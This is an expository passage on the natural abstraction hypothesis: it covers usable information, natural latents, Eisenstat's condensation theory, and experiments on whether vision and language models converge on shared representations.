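One possible remedy is to count only the information that a limited reader can use. In 2020 Yilun Xu and colleagues defined the usable information that $X$ gives about $Y$ as

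$$I_{\mathcal V}(X \to Y) = H_{\mathcal V}(Y) - H_{\mathcal V}(Y \mid X).$$

Here $\mathcal V$ is the set of prediction methods the reader can use, and $H_{\mathcal V}(Y \mid X)$ is the uncertainty about $Y$ that remains when the reader applies the best of them to $X$. If the reader can use every method, usable information equals mutual information.

For example, suppose $X$ is a pair of fair coin tosses and $Y$ is whether they match. The mutual information is 1 bit. But if the reader can only give each toss a weight and add up the results, the usable information is zero, because no choice of weights predicts a match better than chance. If someone else compares the tosses and writes down the answer, the usable information rises to 1 bit.

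The proof of Theorem 1 relies on the fact that mutual information can't rise through processing in this way, so the theorem doesn't automatically hold for limited readers. Suppose $X_1$ and $X_2$ are the same long random string, Alice's latent is the string, and Bob's is a scrambled copy that he can't unscramble. Bob's latent is a mediator because it determines the string in principle, but he can't compute Alice's latent from it.

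You could repair the theorem by strengthening mediation, so that once a limited reader has Bob's latent, also seeing $X_2$ wouldn't help them predict anything that is easy to compute from $X_1$. Bob's scrambled copy fails this condition because $X_2$ reveals the string.

If Bob's latent passes, and Alice's latent is easy to compute from either observable, the reader can compute Alice's latent from Bob's. Bob's latent and $X_2$ together are certainly enough to compute it, and $X_2$ adds nothing once Bob's latent is known, so Bob's latent alone must be enough. The proof is short because the stronger condition already assumes much of the conclusion.

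For some kinds of model, translation is provably easy. Many language models convert the text so far, $x$, into a vector $f(x)$ and have another vector $g(y)$ for each possible next word $y$. The probability of $y$ is proportional to $e^{f(x)\cdot g(y)}$, so for any two words

$$\ln\frac{p(y \mid x)}{p(y_0 \mid x)} = f(x)\cdot\big(g(y)-g(y_0)\big).$$

Nielsen, Marconato and colleagues (2025), in *When Does Closeness in Distribution Imply Representational Similarity?*, review a theorem about two such models whose vectors have the same number of dimensions and which give exactly the same probabilities. The left-hand side is then the same for both. If the vectors vary in every dimension, you can solve these equations for $f(x)$ in each model, and the two solutions differ only by an invertible linear transformation, which is easy to compute and undo.

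### Predictions that nearly agree

This theorem about language models has the same weakness as Wentworth and Lorell's, because it assumes that the two models' predictions match exactly. Nielsen and colleagues prove that the Kullback–Leibler divergence between two models can be arbitrarily small even when their vectors are far from being linear transformations of each other.

For example, suppose two networks classify photos of cats, dogs, trucks and ships by placing them at four points around a circle. The first network orders them cat, dog, truck, ship, and the second orders them cat, truck, dog, ship. No linear transformation turns one arrangement into the other.

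Both networks are very confident and almost always right. Given a picture of a cat, the first network assigns "dog" a probability of about one in a million, because dogs are next to cats on its circle, and "truck" about one in a trillion. The second network reverses these two probabilities. Their predictions diverge by about 0.00002 bits, and this divergence shrinks as the networks become more confident, but their arrangements stay just as different.

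Nielsen and colleagues saw something similar in networks trained on CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs. Some performed equally well but had quite different internal representations. They also defined another distance, which compares the logarithms of the probabilities, so one in a million and one in a trillion are far apart. They proved that models close by this measure have similar representations. In tests on artificial data, wider networks tended to be closer by this measure and to have more similar representations.

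Wentworth and Lorell give their own counterexample, "tiny mixtures". Alice and Bob consider a line that takes in a message of a million random bits, $X_1$, and outputs $X_2$. Alice is almost certain that the line works, while Bob is almost certain that it is broken and outputs unrelated bits. Each gives the other's view a probability of $2^{-50}$, about one in a quadrillion.

Their predictions diverge by about 50 bits, which is small compared with the million bits in the message. But Alice's natural latent is the whole message, while Bob's is a constant, which carries no information about Alice's. Each latent is natural to within about a billionth of a bit under its owner's beliefs. The disagreement isn't quite trivial, since they hold opposite views about the line and could settle the matter by sending one message. Still, the example rules out any theorem that bounds the translation error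 by a modest multiple of the difference in predictions.

*A Robust Natural Latent Over A Mixed Distribution Is Natural* offers a partial remedy. It addresses what makes the redness of a marker the same thing as the redness of a car. Suppose you mix several distributions, such as one for markers and one for cars, and compute a latent from the observables by the same rule in each. If the latent is natural for the mixture, and small changes in the mixture weights don't affect its errors, then it is also approximately natural for each distribution.

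The redundancy error in the mixture is at least the weighted average of the separate errors, so a distribution with weight $\alpha$ has a redundancy error of at most $\epsilon_{red}/\alpha$. When $\alpha$ is tiny, this bound is useless. In Alice's case, it only guarantees that the error is at most about a million bits if the line is broken, and the actual error is that large.

But one latent works for both Alice and Bob. Its value is the message if the two ends match, and "nothing" if they don't. Whatever probability you give to the line working, knowing either end leaves at most 1 bit of uncertainty about this latent, and the latent accounts for practically everything the ends share. Alice and Bob could both use this latent and differ only in which value they expect. However, Alice has little reason to prefer it to the message itself, since by her own estimate the improvement is about a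 billionth of a bit.

### Minds that want different things

*Abstractions are not Natural* describes a game on a six-by-six board of pixels, each starting out black or white at random. A player moves a cursor around the board and can flip the pixel under it. System A gets a point for every black pixel in the top half and every white pixel in the bottom half. System B gets a point for every white pixel on the outer rim and every black pixel in the inner four-by-four square.

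Both systems see the whole board and need short programs, so they can't store a separate rule for each of the 36 pixels. A will probably form the concepts "top half" and "bottom half", and B will form "rim" and "middle". Their different goals lead them to different concepts, even though they share the same world, senses and limits.

The post concludes that when minds share concepts, it is almost entirely because the minds are similar. It suggests that, for any abstraction, you could design a mind that lacks it by changing the mind's senses, limits or goals. If the hypothesis covers only minds that are similar in all these ways, it comes close to the trivial claim that identical systems have identical concepts.

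In the comments, a defender of the hypothesis accepted only one condition for convergence, that the minds live in roughly the same environment. Different senses matter less as minds become more capable. For example, people can't see infrared light or radio waves, but they now have concepts of both. The defender also agreed that minds with different goals should converge, and that the hypothesis would be false if they didn't. But this applies only if their circumstances reward general-purpose abilities and they acquire them. A narrower mind may use only some of the natural abstractions. A mind could also do without abstractions by simulating everything in full detail, but that would take an enormous amount of computation.

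But the defender who gives this reply also thinks full generality requires being able to use nearly all natural abstractions. If that is part of what "general" means, generally capable minds converge by definition. Testing the hypothesis would require a separate measure of generality, such as the range of tasks a system can do. The defender's claim that natural abstractions form a discrete set is easier to test, because if it is true, even narrow minds won't use a continuous range of slightly different concepts.

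The pixel game is also an unusual world because its pixels start out independent. Knowing one part of the board gives you no information about another, and the only natural latent is a constant. The systems have nothing in the world to converge on, so it isn't surprising that their concepts come from their goals.

Another commenter suggested putting both systems on one board, where each would have to learn the other's concepts to predict its moves. Natural latents can then appear. Suppose you find a finished board and don't know whether A or B played on it. The two perfect boards differ in 18 of the 36 pixels, so you can identify the player from any one of these, and then you know every pixel. The player's identity is therefore an exact natural latent between any two regions that each contain at least one of those 18 pixels.

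Even in a world full of natural latents, a mind with limited memory has to choose which ones to track, and its goals will affect the choice. Honeybees dance to tell each other where to find nectar. People learned to read the dance, which supports the claim that capable minds can pick up each other's concepts. But learning to read it took years of study, and hardly anyone does so unless they set out to understand bees.

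Alex Altair, whose conversation with the author prompted the post, suggested a more precise version of the hypothesis, in which small changes in a system's goals would change its abstractions only slightly, and a large change in its abstractions would require exponentially different goals. Proving this would require ways to measure the distance between two sets of goals and between two sets of abstractions. The author hadn't seen any work that did so.

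### Condensation and the library of notebooks

Eisenstat's theory of condensation is a second formal approach to shared concepts. It starts from the questions someone might need to answer. In *Condensation*, a review of the theory, Abram Demski explains it using the example of a library of notebooks.

Guests come to an information desk and may ask several questions at once. Each notebook has a tag for every question it helps answer, and the clerk must fetch every notebook with a tag for any of the guest's questions. You want to minimize the total text the clerk fetches, no matter how much storage or thinking that takes.

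In the earlier example, two strings of 20 random bits always share their first ten bits. A guest may ask for the first string, the second or both.

| How you organize the notebooks | Bits fetched for string 1 | Bits fetched for string 2 | Bits fetched for both |
|---|---|---|---|
| One notebook for each string | 20 | 20 | 40 |
| One notebook for everything | 30 | 30 | 30 |
| One shared notebook and two private ones | 20 | 20 | 30 |

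Ordinary compression minimizes only the total size, so it allows a single notebook for everything. *Condensation and relevance* describes the advantage of separate notebooks as local relevance, meaning that you can answer a typical question from a small part of the information.

No library could do better than the version with a shared notebook for any set of questions, because the strings themselves contain this much information. Eisenstat calls this a perfect condensation. The shared notebook contains the ten matching bits, which are also the natural latent. With two observables, a perfect condensation exists exactly when an exact natural latent does. With more observables, there can be a notebook for every group of questions, and some notebooks can depend on others. For instance, a notebook on fluid mechanics can assume that you also have the one on differential equations, if the clerk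 always fetches the two together.

In the library picture, Eisenstat's agreement theorem is about the notebooks whose tags include a given group of questions. If Alice and Bob both have perfect libraries, each person's collection of these notebooks determines the other's. If the libraries are only nearly perfect, some information may have moved into neighboring notebooks, so you may need a slightly larger collection from one library to recover the collection from the other.

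Eisenstat gives Bob less freedom than Wentworth and Lorell do, because Bob's library must be well organized too. This requirement lets Eisenstat compare whole systems of concepts at different scales. Demski reports that Eisenstat sees Wentworth's theory as too objective, because it suggests that there is one correct way to represent the world. But the current mathematics of condensation also gives conditions under which only one set of latents is correct, up to relabeling.

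Condensation partly answers the objection about goals. If a perfect condensation exists, the best library doesn't depend on how often each question is asked, so the same library is best for Alice, who mostly asks about the first string, and Bob, who mostly asks about both. But they still need the same list of questions, which is much like agreeing on how to divide the world into observables. Condensation also doesn't count the clerk's computation, so a notebook could be in a code that takes a billion years to read.

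Some data have no perfect condensation. Suppose three guests each ask a yes-or-no question. The first two answers are independent coin tosses, and the third is whether the first two match. Each answer contains 1 bit, any two contain 2 bits, and all three contain only 2 bits. Reaching these minimums for every set of questions would require the notebook for each pair of questions to contain 1 bit and the notebook for all three to contain minus 1 bit, which is impossible.

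Demski also finds the rules of the library artificial. If guests could ask only one question at a time, you could write a separate notebook for each answer and would have no reason to put shared information in one place. Demski suggests also penalizing storage, which would reward sharing even with single questions, but nobody has worked out whether an equally neat theorem would follow.

*Research directions in condensation* describes a looser version, almost perfect condensation, in which you may need several observables to work out a latent. For example, suppose you have many dice with unknown biases, and each observation is the sum from rolling two of them. You learn little about either die from a single sum, but you can work out all the biases from enough sums. If Alice and Bob both have almost perfect condensations, and no two of their latents affect nearly the same observations, their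 latents should match one to one. Without that separation, the match is looser, as it was for the random walk.

The separation can fail in ordinary scenes. If a tree is much larger than any of its branches, you can judge its overall shape without looking at any one branch, so the tree and the branch can have separate latents. But if one branch makes up a large part of the tree, you can't know the tree's shape without it, and the one-to-one result doesn't apply.

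## Tests of convergence between models and between minds

The argument that limited memory and unreliable inputs lead minds to use natural latents is only intuitive, so the case for the universality hypothesis depends largely on experiments. Nearly all of these experiments compare trained neural networks with each other. Few involve people, and hardly any measure mediation or redundancy.

### Pictures and their captions

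*The Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Huh, Cheung and colleagues, 2024) proposes that networks trained on different data for different purposes are converging on a shared statistical model of reality. A network turns each input into a vector, and similar inputs usually get nearby vectors. You can therefore compare two networks by checking whether they place the same inputs close together, even if their vectors are very different.

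Huh and colleagues compared vision models with language models using about a thousand Wikipedia images with captions. For each image, they listed the ten images that the vision model placed nearest to it and the ten captions that the language model placed nearest to its caption. They then counted how many images on the first list had their captions on the second. The score is the average fraction shared, which would be about 0.01 for unrelated models. Better language models matched vision models more closely, and better vision models matched language models more closely, but the score reached only 0.16, or 1.6 shared neighbors out of ten. Huh and colleagues leave open whether the remaining gap is noise or real disagreement. They also compared 78 vision models with one another and found that the ones that did well on more tasks were more alike.

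Their explanation is that few representations suit many tasks at once, that larger networks are better at finding them, and that networks favor simple solutions. They also have a theorem about contrastive learning, a training method in which a network learns to tell whether two observations occurred close together in time. With ideal training, the vectors satisfy

$$f(x_a)\cdot f(x_b) = \log\frac{P(x_a \mid x_b)}{P(x_a)} + c.$$

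Two observations therefore get the same vector exactly when they give the same predictions about what occurs nearby. So $f$ is a minimal sufficient statistic, and the theorem has no redundancy condition. To extend the theorem to pictures and captions, Huh and colleagues assume that each determines the underlying event completely. The whole event is then an exact natural latent between picture and caption, and neither contains anything the other lacks. Huh and colleagues acknowledge that real captions leave out most of the picture.

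The comparison between vision and language is closer to Gács and Körner's problem than to Wentworth and Lorell's, because one model receives only the picture and the other only the caption, so a low score is weak evidence against natural latents. Two networks could also score low despite containing the same information, if they arrange it so differently that their nearest neighbors don't match. The experiment tests only the universality hypothesis.

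### Disputes about the measures

Other researchers have since argued about what the scores show. In *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026) identified two ways larger networks can look more alike by chance. Measures that compare the similarities between all pairs of inputs, such as centered kernel alignment (CKA), give higher scores to networks whose vectors have more dimensions, even when the networks are unrelated. Researchers also usually report the best match among all pairs of layers, so deeper networks have more chances of a good match.

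They corrected for both by shuffling the captions many times, finding the best match each time, and counting only similarity above what shuffling usually produced. Across 204 pairs of vision and language models, the correlation between CKA and the language model's ability fell from 0.86 to 0.45, while the correlation for shared neighbors stayed near 0.85. They concluded that networks are converging on which inputs are neighbors but not on the distances between them. *Representation Alignment Rests on Linear Structure* (2026) likewise reports that performance is linked to similarity only for the neighbor measure.

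But in a small collection, the nearest neighbor may not be close. Koepke, Zverev and colleagues (2026) give the example of a photograph of a car in *Back into Plato's Cave*. With millions of images to choose from, a vision model finds a car in the same pose, while a language model finds a caption about the same model of car. When they enlarged the collection from 1,024 items to 15 million, the overlap between a vision model's neighbors and a language model's fell from 0.135 to 0.008. Pairs of vision models and pairs of language models kept overlaps of 0.35 to 0.62 in the larger collections. The overlap between vision and language held steady only if the number of neighbors grew with the collection, to 150,000 out of 15 million.

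Koepke and colleagues conclude that vision and language models share broad categories but little fine detail. Longer captions increased the agreement between them, but only up to 100 to 250 words. Even then, on a measure that ranks all the distances between images, vision and language models agreed only 51–58% as much as two vision models did. Among the 55 language models they tested, recent ones no longer matched vision models better as they improved at reasoning, though the trend partly continued on benchmarks closer to next-word prediction.

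Part of this pattern is what you'd expect from redundancy. You can usually tell from either a picture or its caption that the picture shows a car, but the car's pose is often only in the picture. Longer captions can describe the pose too, though, so the plateau suggests that the models also organize shared information differently. Koepke and colleagues didn't measure in bits how well the picture and the caption each determine the category, or test whether the two are independent given the category. Their results are therefore at most suggestive about the mathematics of redundancy.

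You, Jang and colleagues (2026) objected in *What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* that Gröger and colleagues had changed both the scale and the quantity being compared, by setting local neighbors against global distances. They built a global measure that didn't use distances, based on the shortest network of links that connects all the inputs, and found that larger models shared more of these links, just as they shared more neighbors. They then gave less weight to shared links whose lengths differed between the models. When a 7% difference was enough to halve a link's weight, the neighbor score fell to 39% of its original value and the global score to 35%. With stricter settings, the trend with model size also flattened.

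Shi, Han and colleagues (2026), in *From Plato to Aristotle*, found problems with all of these interpretations. About 88% of the shared links in You and colleagues' measure join an input to its nearest neighbor, so it mostly repeats the local test. The collapse in Koepke and colleagues' larger collections comes at least partly from comparing shorter distances. Gröger and colleagues' correction is sensitive to the choice of the best layer. With a fixed layer instead, either halfway through the network or at the end, corrected CKA still tended to rise with the size of the language model.

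It is therefore still unclear whether models are converging on the same overall arrangement of inputs. There is better evidence that vision and language models agree on broad categories, and models of the same kind agree much more closely. None of these measurement studies tests the mathematics of redundancy.

### Translation between text models

Text embeddings are vectors that summarize whole passages. If two embedding models have different base networks, their vectors for the same passage usually can't be compared directly. In *Harnessing the Universal Geometry of Embeddings*, Jha, Zhang and colleagues (2025) trained a translator called vec2vec on a million vectors from each of two models. The two sets came from different passages, so the training data contained no matching pairs.

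vec2vec maps vectors from both models into a shared space and then into either model's own space. Its training rewards translated vectors that a second network can't distinguish from real ones. It also penalizes vectors that change when translated there and back, and translations that alter how similar passages are to one another. In one test pair, removing any of these parts reduced the accuracy from 91% to zero.

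The table shows how often a translated vector was closer to the right vector than to any other candidate. There were 800 candidates for the tweets and 8,192 for the rest. The first three rows cover text models with different base networks. CLIP was trained on images as well as text.

| Test | Right vector ranked first |
|---|---|
| Questions and Wikipedia answers, as in training | 82–100% |
| Tweets | 53–100% |
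| Medical records | 1–60% |
| Questions and answers, to or from CLIP | 0–72% |

This is stronger evidence for universality than a similarity score, because the arrangement of the vectors alone was enough to work out which ones correspond. It also partly answers the objection that Wentworth and Lorell's theorems guarantee translation only in principle. The translator had never trained on text like medical records, so its lower accuracy on them needn't mean that the models represent medicine differently. The translator also needs plenty of data. In one test, its accuracy was 81% with 50,000 vectors from one of the models, but 1% with 10,000.

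Jha and colleagues limit their conjecture to networks with the same objective and kind of data. Their method, vec2vec, translates the whole vector, whether or not its contents are redundant in the text, so the study isn't evidence for or against the redundancy mathematics.

### Different solutions to the same task

In *A Toy Model of Universality*, Chughtai, Chan and Nanda (2023) found less agreement when they looked inside small networks. Chan is also one of the three 2023 critics. One of their tasks used the 120 ways to rearrange five objects. The network was given two rearrangements and had to name the single rearrangement that gives the same result as doing one after the other.

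Chughtai and colleagues concluded that the networks turn each rearrangement into a matrix, multiply the two matrices, and read off the answer. Mathematicians know several basic sets of matrices that work this way. The simplest uses only +1 and −1, depending on whether the rearrangement takes an even or odd number of swaps. Across 50 training runs that differed only in their random seed, the networks chose different sets and different numbers of sets. Chughtai and colleagues call this weak universality because the networks drew on one family of solutions but not on the same members of it. Dashiell Stander and colleagues later disputed the shared algorithm itself, arguing that such networks use a different method based on subgroups.

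By Wentworth and Lorell's standard, the networks differ less than this suggests. Every basic set of matrices for this task fully determines the rearrangement, except the set with only +1 and −1 and a trivial one that is the same for every input. Two networks that use different sets can therefore contain the same information in different forms. The task also has no redundancy to find, because the two input rearrangements are independent and their only natural latent is a constant. The result is evidence against universal features, but it doesn't test the redundancy mathematics.

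Later work suggests that small networks keep such differences. *Behavioral Convergence Without Representational Convergence* (2026) compares digit-recognition networks with two different training histories. When their accuracy differed by at most 0.2 percentage points, their internal representations still differed by an average of 0.139 on the paper's scale. In five pairs that trained for much longer, the difference was 0.190, so more training didn't seem to remove it.

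Huh and colleagues would expect convergence mainly in networks that must perform many tasks. *Convergent World Representations and Divergent Tasks* (2026) supports this with a simulated world. Networks that were each trained on several tasks developed similar representations, even when they had no tasks in common. But some tasks made it harder to add new entities later, because the networks stored the new entities apart from their existing map of the world. This study, too, concerns only universality.

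### Shared data or a shared world?

The main rival explanation is that models agree because people made their training data. Photographs and web pages mostly show things that people notice, at sizes and distances that suit human eyes. A vision model and a language model may both have a category for cats because people photograph cats and write about them. The models' similar designs and training methods could also contribute to the agreement. Huh and colleagues acknowledge that researchers' preference for humanlike systems could too.

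*Displacement Geometry Captures Platonic Shared Reality Across Models and Modalities* (2026) states that today's large models cannot have completely independent training data, and that how to separate the effects of shared data from those of shared world structure remains an open question. Comparing vision models with language models helps a little because they are trained on different kinds of data, but people still chose both the images and the text.

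Similar designs may matter as well. *Convergence Without Understanding* (2026) reports an average CKA of 0.864 between untrained language models and 0.612 between trained ones. It concludes that training drives models apart, and that the remaining similarity comes from shared designs and data. However, the untrained score is hard to interpret because a network with random weights can pass on much of its input, so two such networks may group sentences by shared words without having learned any concepts. Untrained networks had almost no similarity by the measure in *Displacement Geometry*.

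Comparisons with people have the same problem. *Brain-Language Model Alignment* (2025), a review, treats brain activity as another view of the reality behind images and text. On this view, if the Platonic hypothesis is right, larger models and models trained on more tasks should match brain recordings better. But language models learn from text that people wrote, so a match could come from the text. The study of color names avoids this problem by comparing people with each other, but they all have similar eyes, which could also explain any agreement.

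To separate the explanations, you would need to vary the structure of the world and the sharing of data independently. A simulation could contain some variables that you can read from many places, like temperature, and others that are just as useful for the training tasks but readable from only one place. You would train networks of different designs on records from different sensors, with no records in common. If redundancy in the world causes convergence, the networks should share the first kind of variable more than the second.

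You would then remove the repetition from the world and train the networks again with the same sensors and designs. If they agreed as much as before, redundancy couldn't be the cause. You could also give some networks the same records, to see how much that adds to their agreement. *Convergent World Representations and Divergent Tasks* comes closest to this design, but it compares different sets of tasks rather than amounts of redundancy.

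Outside a simulation, you could compare a language model with a model trained only on readings from scientific instruments. This would be a weaker test, because people choose what the instruments measure and where they point.

### Direct tests of natural latents

There still seems to be no sizable direct test of natural latents, either in trained networks or in human concepts. In the summer of 2022, Wentworth ran some fairly simple checks on networks trained on MNIST, a standard set of handwritten digits, but he examined information at a distance rather than redundancy or mediation. When critics complained about the lack of experiments, he replied that for the unsettled details of the theory, it was hard to know whether you were measuring the right thing.

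That was a reasonable answer in 2023, but the 2025 definitions give errors in bits that an experimenter could measure. In the closest existing experiment, by Kleinman and colleagues, a network recovered the shape, scale and viewing angle that two images had in common, but they had trained it to look for common variables.

A direct test could use the same kind of images with networks trained for ordinary purposes, such as filling in missing parts of a picture. You could use the simulator's settings to calculate the mediation and redundancy errors of many possible latents. You could then check whether the networks represent the latents with small errors more reliably than other variables equally useful for the task. As in tests of causal abstraction, the functions that read the latents from the networks would have to be simple.

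A similar test could show people unfamiliar objects with some features that they can infer from any part of the object and others that they can infer from only one part. If people who learned about the objects independently of each other tended to categorize them by the first kind of feature, that would support both halves of the natural abstraction hypothesis.
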